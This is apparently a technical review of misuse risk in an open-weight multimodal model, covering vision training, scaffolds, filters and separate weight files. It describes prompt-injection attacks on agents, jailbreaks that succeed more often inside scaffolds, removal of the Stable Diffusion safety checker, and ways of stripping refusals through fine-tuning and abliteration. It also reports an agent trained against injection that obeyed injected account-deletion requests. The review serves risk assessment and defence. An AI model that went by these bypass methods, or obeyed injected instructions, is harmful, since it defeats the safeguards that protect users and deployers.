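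Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text and not the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, but the two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Five models appear in both studies, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, adding an empty image changed how often those models refused harmful requests by less than seven points. The large drops came in models that Li and colleagues did not test. Li and colleagues also chose harmful intentions that models reliably refuse as text. They did not use harmless requests that sound risky, where an image often has its largest effect. The text probably does matter most when current models receive plainly harmful typed requests, but a developer would have to test each model to be sure.

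Other work also finds that refusals depend heavily on typed words. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that explicit harmful text is crucial for a model to recognize danger, so a model can fail to refuse a harmless-looking question when only the picture reveals the harm. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that older models from the LLaVA and VILA families refused harmful prompts less often when part of the prompt was an image, especially on medical topics. But those models often failed to refuse even plain-text prompts, so their refusal rates had less room to fall.

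Vision also lets many models answer with a point or a box that marks an object in the picture, which a robot or an agent can then act on. Glimmer can produce such boxes. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they asked for words or for a mark on the image. Five models refused the requests for a mark less often, by 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the type of harm, and safety instructions in the system prompt did not close the gap. This matters for agents that use a screen, because a model that has learned to refuse only requests for harmful written answers could still point to the button that does the harm.

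Developers can extend a model's text refusals to images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) finds the direction in the language model's internal vectors that separates refusing from answering, and strengthens that direction when the input calls for it. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) adds trained arrays of numbers, called tensors, that help a model apply its text-based safety behaviour to images. Shayegani and colleagues trained models on examples of refusing to mark harmful things, and on harmless examples to keep them from refusing too much.

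### Training a language model to use pictures

Most developers who add vision also train the language model on pictures with accompanying text, and this can damage its refusals even if the training data is harmless. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, tested this on Llama-2-Chat 7B, a text model from 2023 with strong refusal training. They first removed unsafe text and images from two standard training sets, and then tried adding safety training in two ways:

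| Training | Harmful answers, text tests | Harmful answers, image tests | Harmless questions refused | Score on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| Images | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Images and safety together | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Images first, then safety | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

The rise from 10.4% to 54.4% comes mostly from prompts written to get around refusals. On the other text test, harmful answers rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The original model had been far too cautious, and the modified one also refused fewer harmless questions, so part of the change was a general loss of caution. Its other language skills stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only for usefulness would have missed the problem.

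Safety training on images restored the refusals, but when it was the last training step, the model also refused most harmless questions and scored lower on image tasks. Nearly all of that drop came from one of three benchmarks, where the score fell from 61% to 2%. Lee and colleagues got a better balance by averaging the weights of a safe model and a capable one in a ratio of 4 to 6. Freezing layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusals, preserved more of the text refusals but helped only modestly with pictures, probably because the original model had never learned to refuse pictures at all.

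These results are from an old model, and newer ones do better. In six of the models that Li and colleagues tested, a developer had added a vision encoder to a text model. These six refused 86% to 98% of harmful typed requests, and Glimmer refused a similar share, 90.1%, of a different set. Nobody measured the same model before and after image training, so we can't tell from these figures how that training changed refusals. But a finished model with vision can still refuse most harmful text, at least when a company with a safety team makes it.

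The risk is higher when someone downloads a text model, trains it on pictures and does no further training. That person may not intend any misuse and may not notice that the model now refuses less often. Removing the encoder afterwards would not restore the refusals, because the training changed the language model's weights. A developer can avoid this by freezing the language model and training only the projector. The model then handles typed requests exactly as before, but Lee and colleagues note that early models of this kind were worse at using images.

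### Replacing the encoder or the projector

No published experiment seems to have isolated how replacing an encoder or projector affects refusals. The model uses neither part to process text-only requests, so replacing them cannot change whether it refuses those requests, as long as the language model's weights stay the same.

A new encoder has to produce vectors that the projector can use, so one with a different width or internal format requires a newly trained projector. When a request includes a picture, a more accurate encoder might help the language model recognise a dangerous scene and refuse, but it might also give the model the details it needs to answer. The large differences between existing models do not show which effect is stronger, because those models also have different language models and safety training.

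In principle, someone could train a projector whose vectors push the language model towards complying. Zhang and colleagues showed that a similar change can affect refusals, though they made it in the middle of the language model. They calculated the average change that an empty image makes to one internal vector and added it to requests without an image. The model then refused 65 of 100 harmless requests, up from 44, while a random change of the same size had no clear effect. A hostile projector would therefore be more dangerous than a hostile drafter, whose proposals the main model can reject. But it would work only when its owner supplied a picture, and an owner with the skill to train such a projector could edit the language model instead.

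### When a language model is the text encoder of an image generator

A language model can also be part of another system. Most image generators have a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which gradually refines random noise into a picture that fits those vectors. Older text encoders, such as CLIP and T5, were not chatbots and had no refusal training. Newer generators often use a full language model as the encoder. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes one that uses Qwen3-VL-8B, on the reasoning that a generator can draw only what its encoder captures from the prompt.

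Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97% of the harmful requests in Zhang and colleagues' test when used as a chatbot. When it serves as the text encoder for a diffusion model, it can't refuse, because a refusal consists of tokens and the diffusion model uses only the language model's internal vectors. Refusal training may still have altered those vectors, but the diffusion model has learned to draw whatever they describe.

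Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, provide some indirect evidence. They gave four generators 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and counted a picture as unsafe if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. They then repeated the test with a safety correction added to the encoder's vectors:

| Generator | Text encoder | Unsafe pictures | With correction |
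|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | CLIP and T5 | 30.7% | 3.8% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | CLIP and T5 | 28.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 38.4% | 8.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3 | 30.4% | 0.2% |

The two generators with language models as encoders produced about as many unsafe pictures as the others, or more. If refusals carried over, they should have produced fewer. The generators differ in training data and design, so this doesn't prove that refusal training has no effect, but any effect is too small to stand out.

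The correction shows that the encoder's vectors do contain information about harm. Poppi and colleagues compared safe and unsafe descriptions of similar scenes inside an ordinary language model, calculated the average difference, and translated it into the format of each generator's encoder. The figures above are for their strongest version, which also lowered the quality of some pictures. Z-Image-Turbo's score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 31.7 to 73.5. Even a random correction reduced Qwen-Image's unsafe pictures to 22.2%, so part of the improvement came from disturbing the generator. A weaker version of Poppi and colleagues' correction reduced them to 17.1% with almost no loss of quality.

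A developer can also build protection into the encoder. *SafeText* (2025) fine-tunes a text encoder so that its vectors for unsafe prompts lead to harmless pictures. It leaves the diffusion model unchanged, so the safeguard is only in the encoder. A user can't leave the encoder out, because the generator needs one, but anyone who has the original one can put it back. If an encoder has only ordinary refusal training, replacing it with a version whose refusals have been removed would probably achieve little, since those refusals weren't protecting anything.

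Refusals can work in a model that writes before it draws. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained one such model, Janus-Pro, to answer unsafe prompts with a written refusal, which ended the turn before any picture began. This protection works only if the software lets the model write first and the model recognises the request. In tests that used feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content, all but one of the trained models never refused when the prompt used a rare expression for feet.

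### Removing vision or adding it

Adding vision to a model that its developer tested only on text matters more for misuse than removing vision. Removing it takes away abilities and leaves the model's answers to typed requests unchanged. Some of the abilities that vision adds are useful for surveillance or for operating other people's accounts through a screen, and nobody has measured which requests the modified model refuses. Withholding the vision encoder wouldn't reliably prevent this, since Lee and colleagues added vision to a text model using publicly available training data.

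Glimmer is a mild case, because Meta's safety evaluations covered questions about images as well as chat. A user who starts with the language-model file and later adds Meta's encoder has a combination that Meta intended and tested. The concern is greater when an outsider adds vision to a text-only model and offers the result to the public. A malicious owner doesn't need images to get around refusals, but a host that relies on the original developer's text-only safety tests may not know that its version answers requests the original would have refused.

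## What is lost when the scaffold and its filters are left out?

Removing the scaffold removes every outside limit on Glimmer's actions, but it also leaves the model able only to produce text. Someone who wants to misuse it therefore has more reason to keep the tools and switch off the checks. Filters are even easier to leave out, because Meta released none with Glimmer, although it tested the model in systems that had them.

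### What a scaffold does

Suppose an owner asks an assistant built on Glimmer to pay an invoice that arrived by email. A well-equipped scaffold would handle the request like this:

1. It combines the owner's message with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions and lists the available tools.
2. It runs the message through an input filter, which can stop a dangerous request before it reaches the model.
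3. It passes the text to the model, which answers with a command to open the email.
4. It checks that its settings allow this command, runs it, and returns the email to the model marked as text from an outsider.
5. When the model issues a command to transfer money, which is hard to undo, it pauses and asks the owner to confirm.
6. It runs the final reply through an output filter and records every step in a log.

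Many setups skip some of these steps. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking. The download page for Glimmer's compressed files offers a command that connects the model to OpenClaw. This command sets everything up without asking the user any questions and includes an option named "accept-risk".

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recommends several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. In Zhang and colleagues' test, for example, Glimmer failed to refuse 9.9% of harmful typed requests. A filter that caught four in five of these would cut the figure to about 2%. A real filter would probably help less, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter. Bengio and colleagues note that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can defeat several at once.

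### What Glimmer does without these checks

Training gave Glimmer behaviors that overlap with some of the scaffold's work. According to Meta's technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the policies Meta taught through training data include confirming irreversible actions, respecting the scaffold's boundaries and resisting injected instructions. The table compares these behaviors with what only a scaffold can do.

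| Situation | What training taught Glimmer to do | What only a scaffold can do |
|---|---|---|
| A web page contains hidden instructions | Treat the page as untrusted and ignore its orders | Label the page as outside text; block the resulting action |
| The model could use a tool it was not given | Use only the tools listed in the system prompt | Decline to run anything else |
| An action cannot be undone | Ask first | Hold the action until a person approves it |
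| The user makes a harmful request | Refuse | Block the request with a filter, or alert someone |
| Something has already gone wrong | – | Provide a record of what happened |

Meta reinforced the first habit by penalising Glimmer whenever it carried out an attacker's instruction, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task and for recognising untrusted text in its reasoning. Meta also varied the format of tool results during training, which should help Glimmer keep these habits in unfamiliar scaffolds. But a trained habit only makes good behaviour likely, whereas a permission check is ordinary code that applies every time.

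*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training alone can never make an agent safe, because the model's input doesn't show who has the authority to order an action. In its example, an agent reads a document asking it to delete a user's account as part of a quality test, and can't tell from the wording whether the writer is entitled to ask for this. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist injected instructions obeyed 78% of such requests, because it had learned to look for suspicious words and these requests contained none.

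One failed defence doesn't show that training is useless, and Meta's method may avoid this particular mistake because it penalises harmful actions directly. But any model can only infer whether the sender of a message has authority, while a scaffold that has a record of the sender can check.

### How often injected instructions succeed

Meta measured Glimmer's resistance to injected instructions with the Siren AgentDojo test, which combines 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel booking, office work and online shopping with 35 malicious goals, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments, to produce 949 scenarios. In each scenario, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, hides an instruction in data that the agent will read and rewrites it after each failure, for up to six attempts. (The results table uses the label "ASR@5", which suggests five attempts, or perhaps a first attempt and five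 revisions.) Fixed rules determine whether the agent carried out the malicious goal and whether it completed the user's task.

The attacker succeeded against Glimmer in 28.4% of scenarios, or about 270. The rate was 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, two open models of similar size. Glimmer completed the user's task 94.2% of the time.

Those two figures for Glimmer add up to more than 100%. If Meta counted both over the same runs, the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted in at least 22.6% of scenarios. *AgentDojo* (2024), the original version of the test, rules out this overlap by counting a user's task as solved only if the attack had no side effects. An owner whose agent did both would see the task completed and might not suspect anything, which makes logs and confirmation requests more valuable.

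The 28.4% doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in everyday use, because most attackers don't get several attempts with feedback, and Meta's description of the test mentions neither a filter nor a person who approves payments. It also doesn't measure whether Glimmer would help a malicious owner, since the owner in this test is the victim.

The system prompt can change such results considerably. *Render Before Reading* (2026) ran AgentDojo on Claude Haiku 4.5 and recorded no successful attacks under the default prompt, partly because the model often put off financial actions when the details were unclear. To test its defences properly, the researchers wrote a prompt telling the model that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. Many owners might write a similar prompt because they find the questions annoying.

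### The same model in different scaffolds

*ClawSafety* (2026) tested how well several models running in OpenClaw resisted instructions hidden in skills (files that extend what the agent can do), emails and web pages. On average, attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time through skills, 60.5% through emails and 38.4% through web pages. OpenClaw gives skills the same level of trust as its own system instructions, so part of the weakness comes from how the scaffold presents the text. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had different weaknesses in different scaffolds.

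*AgentHazard* (2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks on a computer. Attacks on the same models succeeded more often in OpenClaw and another scaffold, IFlow, than in Anthropic's Claude Code. The paper attributes the difference to the scaffolds' system prompts, permission boundaries and tool handling. This matters for Glimmer because Meta built it to work with OpenClaw.

A scaffold can also make a model more willing to answer its own user's harmful requests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four of OpenAI's GPT models, with and without five scaffolds built for scientific research. They made each direct request three times and counted a success if at least one answer was harmful. They also used PAIR, an attack that rewords the request based on the model's previous answers. The table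 shows how much each scaffold changed the success rate, in percentage points.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-6-Luna, direct | GPT-5.2, PAIR | GPT-5.5, PAIR | GPT-6-Luna, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −2 | −20 | +58 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | 0 | +20 | +58 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | 0 | +20 | +54 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | −2 | +6 | +52 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | 0 | +2 | +36 | +6 |

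Leaving out the scaffold usually made harmful answers rarer or made no difference. Adding a scaffold raised PAIR's success rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of four models and five scaffolds, and raised the success rate of direct requests in 10 of the 20. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of the direct requests. PAIR succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-5.2 but only 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

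The small changes in the table mean little, since one request accounts for two percentage points, but chance can't explain increases of 50 points or more. It is less clear how useful the harmful answers were, because GPT-5.5 judged all of them and no chemist checked whether they were correct. Lee and colleagues also don't know which parts of the scaffolds were responsible. They didn't test Glimmer, so its refusals may hold up better or worse.

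*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects on average. Gringras ran 60,112 tests on six models, used directly and in three general-purpose scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered safety scores by 0.8 points each. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model, lowered them by 7.3 points. But in splitting multiple-choice questions it often dropped the answer options, so the models were partly answering different questions. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

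These findings conflict less than they might seem to, because Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusals, whereas Lee and colleagues measured harmful answers. Gringras's averages also combine very different results for different models. On the flattery test, the scaffold that splits questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold will or won't make a model less safe. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that other people build most of the scaffolds that run a company's model, so the developer can't test them all either.

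### What a scaffold adds to a misuser's abilities

Most of Glimmer's agent abilities depend on a scaffold. In Meta's tests, Glimmer scored 76.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, which involves fixing faults in real software, with tools for running commands and editing files. On OSWorld-Verified, the scaffold supplied screenshots and carried out up to 200 steps of clicking and typing. Even on ScreenSpot Pro, which involves finding a button in a screenshot, Glimmer relied on a tool to zoom in and check its answer up to ten times.

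Hugging Face connected Glimmer to its website through a scaffold and added a page of instructions, which began by telling Glimmer to do the work instead of explaining how. Glimmer then found or made a compressed copy of itself, started it on the user's computer and checked that it worked. The same ability to carry out a long technical job would help someone set up fraudulent websites, if Glimmer didn't refuse.

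Some of what a scaffold contributes is easy to reproduce. A line in Glimmer's system prompt sets how long the model reasons. Changing it from low to high raised Glimmer's score on a competitive programming test from 36.2% to 64.1%, and on a mathematics competition from 69.7% to 94.7%. The success rate of injected instructions fell only slightly, from 29.9% to 28.4%. Meta's chat template sets the level to high by default, so users get this benefit with any scaffold or none.

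It is harder to tell how much scaffolds add to a model's scientific knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 50 difficult science questions. It got 62% right by itself, 68% with ChemToolAgent and 70% with Biomni. The gains are only three or four questions, which could be chance. The results do suggest that these two scaffolds didn't make the model more compliant by making it less competent. But exam questions are a poor measure of what a person could achieve with laboratory software and many hours of automated work.

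A misuser can escape a scaffold's limits and still keep these abilities. In OpenClaw, the tools and the approval of commands are separate settings, so an owner can keep the tools without the approval step. Someone who builds a scaffold from scratch can leave the checks out.

### The filter that Meta tested and did not release

In Glimmer's model card, Meta advises deployers to add system protections, which it calls "key to achieving the right helpfulness-safety alignment", and recommends asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. Meta says that, for common uses, it tested Glimmer together with "those safeguards to filter input prompt and output response". It doesn't identify the safeguards in the card, and none of the released files is a filter.

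The technical report doesn't answer this question, because it describes only the training behind Glimmer's safeguards. It also mentions a lightweight safety mechanism, which could be a filter, a system prompt or something else.

Meta may have adapted the sentence about testing from its Llama 3.1 model card without checking that it still applied. The sentence in that card is almost the same, but names Llama Guard 3 as the filter. If Meta did reuse the text this way, the tests might not have included a filter, and the newer card would be wrong about what Meta tested rather than incomplete about what it released.

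A reader can't tell how safe the downloaded files are on their own. Meta's published scorecard covers privacy and injected instructions, but contains no refusal rates for harmful requests, with or without a filter. The evaluations that covered images also deserve less weight because it isn't clear that Meta ran them on the model alone. A filter might have caught some of the harmful answers Glimmer gave when a request included a picture.

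Meta describes adding guardrails to its own hosted assistant "to catch things the model may still miss". It therefore doesn't rely on training alone when it runs a model itself, and people who download Glimmer have to add the other safeguards themselves.

### From the Stable Diffusion safety checker to open filter models

Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, is an early example of a model that came with a filter. Stability AI and its academic partners released it in August 2022. The standard software for running it included a safety checker, a separate model that examined each finished picture. The checker turned the picture into a vector and compared it with stored vectors for 17 unwanted concepts. If the picture was too close to any of them, the software showed a black image instead.

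In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out what the stored vectors stood for and found that the checker targeted sexual content but ignored violence and gore. It also blocked some harmless pictures, which gave well-meaning users a reason to remove it. They could remove it by changing a line or two of code, and popular programs for running Stable Diffusion left it out. The generator worked just as well without the checker, which only examined finished pictures. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data, a safeguard that users couldn't switch off in the software.

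Meta also released filters that developers could attach to its language models. It released Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 (Meta, *Responsible Use Guide*, 2024) and Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and checks both text and images (Hugging Face, 2025). Meta released it with two Prompt Guard 2 models, which screen for attempts to manipulate a model. One has only 86 million parameters, so it can run on almost any computer.

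Other companies have released filters too. In 2025, Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, which comes in several sizes and includes a version that checks an answer while the model is still generating it. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy the deployer writes, so a school and a hospital can use the same filter with different rules.

These filters are easy to adjust as well as remove. Llama Guard 4 works from a list of harmful categories in its prompt, and Hugging Face explains how a deployer can leave some out. A medical service might need to drop a category so that the filter doesn't block ordinary questions about drugs. But the filter can then keep running without checking for a relevant harm, so a deployer's statement that it uses Llama Guard isn't enough to show what the filter blocks.

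Memory is the main obstacle for home users who want to attach one of these filters to Glimmer. Llama Guard 4, if compressed as heavily as Glimmer's smaller build, would take up about 7 GB. Glimmer needs 17 GB for text, so the two would fill a 24 GB graphics card and leave no room for vision or the drafter. A smaller filter would fit more easily. New Glimmer users also might not come across Meta's safety tools, because in 2026 its developer site still listed them under "Llama Protections", separately from the Muse models.

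### Whom do filters restrain?

As is commonly argued, filters protect honest deployers but do nothing to stop a hostile user who owns the computer, because that user can leave them out. If Meta had included Llama Guard 4 with Glimmer, some casual misusers might have kept it, but the Stable Diffusion case suggests that others would soon have offered convenient versions without the filter.

The argument is weaker when someone else runs the model. Even a hostile student who uses a school's copy of Glimmer can't remove the school's filter. But the filter stops misuse only by students who lack the equipment, skill or determination to go elsewhere. The filter also lets the school notice repeated attempts, if the school keeps logs.

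Filters can also help protect an honest owner's agent from strangers. Someone who hides instructions in a web page has no access to the owner's settings, so they have to get past whatever filter the owner has installed. In a test with only 16 cases, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) found that adding a detector reduced successful tailored attacks from nine to five. Because five attacks still succeeded, an owner who installs a filter would also be wise to limit what the agent can do without approval.

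The missing filter therefore matters mainly for honest people who deploy Glimmer and assume their copy is as safe as the system Meta tested. Its absence adds little to what a malicious owner can do. Meta could fix most of the problem by naming the safeguards it used and publishing Glimmer's results with and without them, so deployers would know how much protection they need to add.

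## Do separable parts matter once the weights are open?

Publishing a model in separate files adds little to what someone determined to misuse it can do. Anyone with the weights can split a single file into parts. They can also edit the language model so that it stops refusing requests, which leaving out a vision encoder or drafter would not do. Separate files matter more for people with little skill, and for well-meaning people who lose a safeguard without noticing.

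### The same model in one file or several

A model like Glimmer could be released in two ways. The first release has separate files for the language model, the vision encoder and the drafter. The second has all three in one file, and the official program always loads everything. The weights are identical, and neither release comes with a filter.

For a novice who can follow installation instructions but can't program, separate files mainly affect how much memory the model needs. Glimmer needs about 17 GB for text alone and about 20 GB with every part, so separate files help only people whose computers have between 17 and 20 GB to spare. They don't help anyone get harmful answers, because in both releases the refusals come from the language model. To get harmful answers, the novice needs a copy from which someone else has removed the refusals. Adam Hadley, writing in the Combating Terrorism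 Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), notes that such copies circulate on the same public websites as the originals and are just as easy to get.

A competent developer can split a single weights file into separate ones. The file is essentially a collection of labelled arrays of numbers, and the labels usually show which part of the model each array belongs to. Saving a model can even remove a part as a side effect. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited and re-saved Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model with a built-in drafter. The saved copies lacked the drafter's 15 arrays and still answered questions. Once one developer publishes a divided version, novices can use it too.

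A well-funded group can do all of this and also train replacement parts, so the packaging saves it almost no work.

| User | Separate files | Single file |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Can run the model without vision or the drafter; can download a refusal-removed copy | Has to load every part until someone publishes a divided version; can download a refusal-removed copy |
| Competent developer | Can replace parts and edit the language model | The same, after dividing the file |
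| Well-funded group | Can also train new parts and run very large models | The same |

Meta has in effect published both kinds of release, since its full-precision package combines the language model and the vision encoder.

The comparison would change if the release included a filter. A novice could delete a filter stored in its own file, but would need a developer's help to remove one built into the program. Developers would probably provide that help, as they did with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, so building the filter in would do more to delay novices than to stop them.

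### Why people can undo refusal training

Refusal training changes which reply the model prefers, but leaves in place most of what the model would need to give the other one. Suppose that a reply depends on a single choice between refusing and answering. The model gives each option a score, and if d is the refusal's lead over the answer, then

probability of refusing = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The model refuses 90% of the time when d is 2.2 and 10% of the time when d is −2.2. Refusal training raises d for harmful requests, and further training on examples of compliance lowers it in the same way. Nothing prevents later training from changing the weights that refusal training adjusted.

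Refusals also seem easier to change than most of what a model learns. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier research. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a small share of the weights (about 3%, by one estimate Young cites). A fine-tuned model also tends to slip back towards what it learned before safety training, from a much larger body of text.

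Another way to remove refusals is to edit the weights directly. In many models, the internal vectors for requests the model is about to refuse differ in a consistent way from those for other requests. An edit can prevent the layers from producing that difference, so later layers no longer receive the signal that would lead to a refusal. Researchers disagree about whether nearly all of a model's refusals depend on one such signal or on several. The answer may differ between models, which would help explain why the same edit works well on one and badly on another.

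### What removal costs and how well it works

In the best-known early result, from 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They also succeeded with Meta's open-weight Llama 2, as Gomes recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). That year, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, another team cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%, using one graphics card and less than $200.

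Those models are long out of date, but removal still takes little effort. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that it took only minutes and a few dozen examples, and that techniques meant to prevent tampering had not yet changed this.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, also estimated how useful a model becomes to a misuser once its refusals are gone. They combined two measurements:

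effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

When researchers removed the refusals from five Llama 3 models, the share of dangerous requests the models answered (compliance) rose from typically less than 5% to as much as 95%. The share of multiple-choice biology questions they got right (accuracy) barely changed, and ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest.

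If compliance rose from 5% to 95%, the product would rise from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest model and from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest. Removing refusals is therefore more dangerous in a more capable model, even if both models refused equally often beforehand. The product may overstate the danger, because a model that can pick the right answer to a harmless question may still give poor instructions for something harmful.

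The method affects how well the model works afterwards. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Direct edits to the weights had almost no effect on quality.

Young tested newer models in November 2026, including several close to Glimmer in size. Each model received 972 harmful requests before and after editing, and another AI model judged which replies were refusals. The table shows the refusal rates after editing with the most and least effective of four methods.

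| Model | Before editing | After the most effective edit | After the least effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |

Other people had already removed refusals more effectively from two of these models. A public copy of Qwen3.8-27B modified to remove refusals refused only 1.4% of the requests, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%. Each copy's average score on five ability tests stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

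Newer models were not consistently harder to edit than their predecessors. One method left the older Olmo model refusing 3.6% of requests and the newer one refusing 65.0%. Another method left the older Gemma model refusing 26.6% and the newer one 0.6%. Modest differences between models mean little, because repeating the process on two small models typically changed the result by about nine percentage points.

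Methods for removing a model's refusals vary in how well they work, so an attempt can fail. This gives the public little protection, because once somebody uploads a successfully modified model, others can download it.

A second automatic judge rated only about three-quarters of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful, and the rest may have been vague or evasive. In a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation that Hadley directs, two public models with refusal removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Across all 27 models in the pilot, 57% of replies were full refusals.

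Editing a model can change it in ways that ability tests miss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) gave original and edited models the same evidence about financial markets. The edited models bet on a gain 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often, although none of the models predicted the market better than chance. This should matter little to someone who wants a fraudulent e-mail, but it might matter to a company that adopts an edited model because it refuses fewer legitimate questions.

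### How much the separate parts add

The argument that separability adds little is that leaving parts out changes refusals far less than editing the weights does. In Zhang and colleagues' test, leaving out the image changed how often Glimmer refused harmful requests by only about two percentage points. Editing the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, a model of similar size, lowered its refusal rate by 88 points. The tests used different requests, but that can't explain such a large gap. Leaving parts out therefore gives almost no advantage to someone who has only the original model, and it is unnecessary for someone who has a copy edited not to refuse.

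The opposing argument is that small obstacles prevent some misuse, so a release that removes them allows more of it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. They add that removing a model from a hosting website is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, even though determined ones can find another copy. This is a good argument against putting a filter in its own file and relying on users to keep it. It is hard to apply to Glimmer, because neither of the parts that a novice can leave out contains a refusal.

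The argument about memory is weak for the same reason, and because compression saves far more memory than leaving out a part does. Compression shrinks Glimmer's language model and vision encoder from 59.58 GB to about 18 GB, and leaving out the compressed encoder saves another 1.4 GB. Memory does keep individuals from running the largest models at home. The Combating Terrorism Center describes this as a logistical barrier that would fall if anyone with enough hardware ran a copy with its refusals removed as an online service. Novices could use such a service whether the original model was released as one file or several.

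Recombination gives more support to the view that separable parts matter even when the weights are open. Releasing a model as separate parts, with instructions for connecting them, encourages people to build systems the developer never tested, and some of these refuse less often. For example, people can add a context compressor, a network that condenses a long document into a few vectors so that the language model has less to process. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that a model refused less often when it received its input this way. Compressed harmful requests no longer triggered the model's internal signal for refusing.

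The researchers in that experiment were not trying to weaken the model. They suspect that the compressor learned to preserve a text's meaning, but that its training did not require it to preserve whatever triggers refusals. They restored much of the safe behaviour by adding a refusal-related signal back to the compressed vectors, but a company would have to discover the problem before it could do the same.

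A developer could attach a context compressor to a single-file model too, so separate files are not the cause, but they make such combinations more common and spread responsibility for them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. If one group compresses the model, another replaces the encoder and a third adds a scaffold, each may reasonably assume that someone else tested whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

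A safeguard can also be missing because a host never had it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot in two configurations. Moonshot's own service ran the model behind a filter, while another company hosted the official weights without one. The second configuration also had reasoning switched off, so comparing the two wouldn't show how much the filter contributed. But the second company's customers had one safeguard fewer, although nobody had tampered with the model. Packaging would have prevented this only if Moonshot had built the filter into the released software and the host had used that software.

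### Losing safeguards by accident

Adding vision to a model can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless, and so can fine-tuning it on ordinary text. Neither kind of training rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) trained models on 100 harmless examples and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests. It also trained models on the 100 harmless examples that pushed the weights least directly against the earlier safety training. Choosing these examples reduced the damage, but the models still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests under every form of safety training tested. Screening the training data for harmful content would not have prevented this, because all the examples were harmless.

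The company might not notice the result, either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard evaluations often fail to reveal such losses. Dombrowski and colleagues treat accidental removal as a separate route to misuse, because a well-meaning developer may publish the weakened model or offer it as a service. A malicious user can then get harmful answers from it without editing it.

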